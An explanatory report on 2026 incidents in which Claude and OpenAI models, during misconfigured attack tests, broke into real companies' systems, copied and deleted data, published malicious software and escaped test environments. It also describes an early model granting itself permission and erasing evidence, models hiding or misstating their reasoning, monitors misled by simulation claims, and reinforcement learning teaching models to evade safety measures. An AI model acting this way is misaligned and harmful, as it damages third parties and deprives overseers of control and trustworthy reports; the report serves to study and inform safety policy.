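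Models caused damage this way in 2026. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

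| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had been unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It repeatedly said it was in a simulation |
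| An unnamed internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts | It believed it was in a simulation, then realized it wasn't and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think that everything was simulated. It later changed its mind. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

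Anthropic's own checks gave little protection. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Staff found that incident only after preparing records for METR in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe. METR is now conducting an independent investigation.

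These incidents are less alarming because testers had asked the models to carry out attacks, turned off the usual safeguards, and failed to isolate the tests. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did, and it thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But turning off safeguards and setting a model to attack a computer for 10 to 34 hours is a normal way to test for dangerous capabilities, so a withheld model can work under riskier conditions than a public one.

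Newer models behave better, though not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor too.

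The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a similar case. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how the AI found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's working network. One of the models was unreleased, but that did not protect Hugging Face.

Ordinary office work carries risks as well. Transformer describes how an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it wasn't supposed to touch, then removed the evidence. Anthropic based its argument that the finished model was safe enough partly on the record of Opus 4.6 and earlier models in public use, but it gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable. The argument would be weaker still if a company kept several generations in a row to itself, because none of them would have a record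 of wide public use.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some thought the companies could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to keep future models internal permanently or to stop training new ones.

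An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Axios' sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a count of employees on each side, so it is hard to tell how common the worry is. But the incidents Anthropic disclosed support its claim that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

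A company can also share what a withheld model produces without releasing the model. If an unreleased model proved a theorem, for example, the company could publish the proof for anyone to read. This gives the public some of the benefit while keeping the model away from people who would misuse it. But it also leaves a few companies to decide which questions their best models work on, and it does nothing to prevent accidents inside those companies.

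### Limits on training itself

If a model can do harm before its release, developers may have to decide how capable to make it before they train it. The 2023 open letter proposed one fixed limit, a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on his idea at the end of that month by proposing limits that would move over time. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

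The limit uses Pachocki's measure, perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers can forecast loss better than any particular ability, so a company could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the limit. The limit would also apply to dangers nobody had thought to test for.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he criticized the measure, perplexity, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that open-weight models kept improving about half as fast even when their pretraining loss stayed the same, which supports the first point. A developer could game the measure by keeping some kinds of text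 out of pretraining and teaching the material afterwards, which would make the finished model more capable than its loss suggested.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most serious. Axios' sources blame that method for teaching models to get around safety measures when cheating earns a higher score. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the training that worries them most. Developers could add limits on reinforcement learning or on scores in dangerous-capability tests, but the combined rule would be harder to agree on and check.

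People who want training to stop altogether doubt that developers could show their safeguards were adequate. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that can fool its testers can also pass the test meant to justify raising the limit. On this view, developers should stop while they can still tell whether their tests work. Anthropic disagrees with stopping outright and supports what it calls a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing the most advanced models, partly so that safety research can keep up.

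If one company stopped training new models, the others could continue. If the current lag held, open-weight models would match the company's best system within about four to seven months, without its safeguards. The lag might grow, because developers of open models learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train on their models' answers, and they might have less of both to draw on. But a lasting halt would require an agreement that included Chinese developers and a way to detect large, unannounced training runs.
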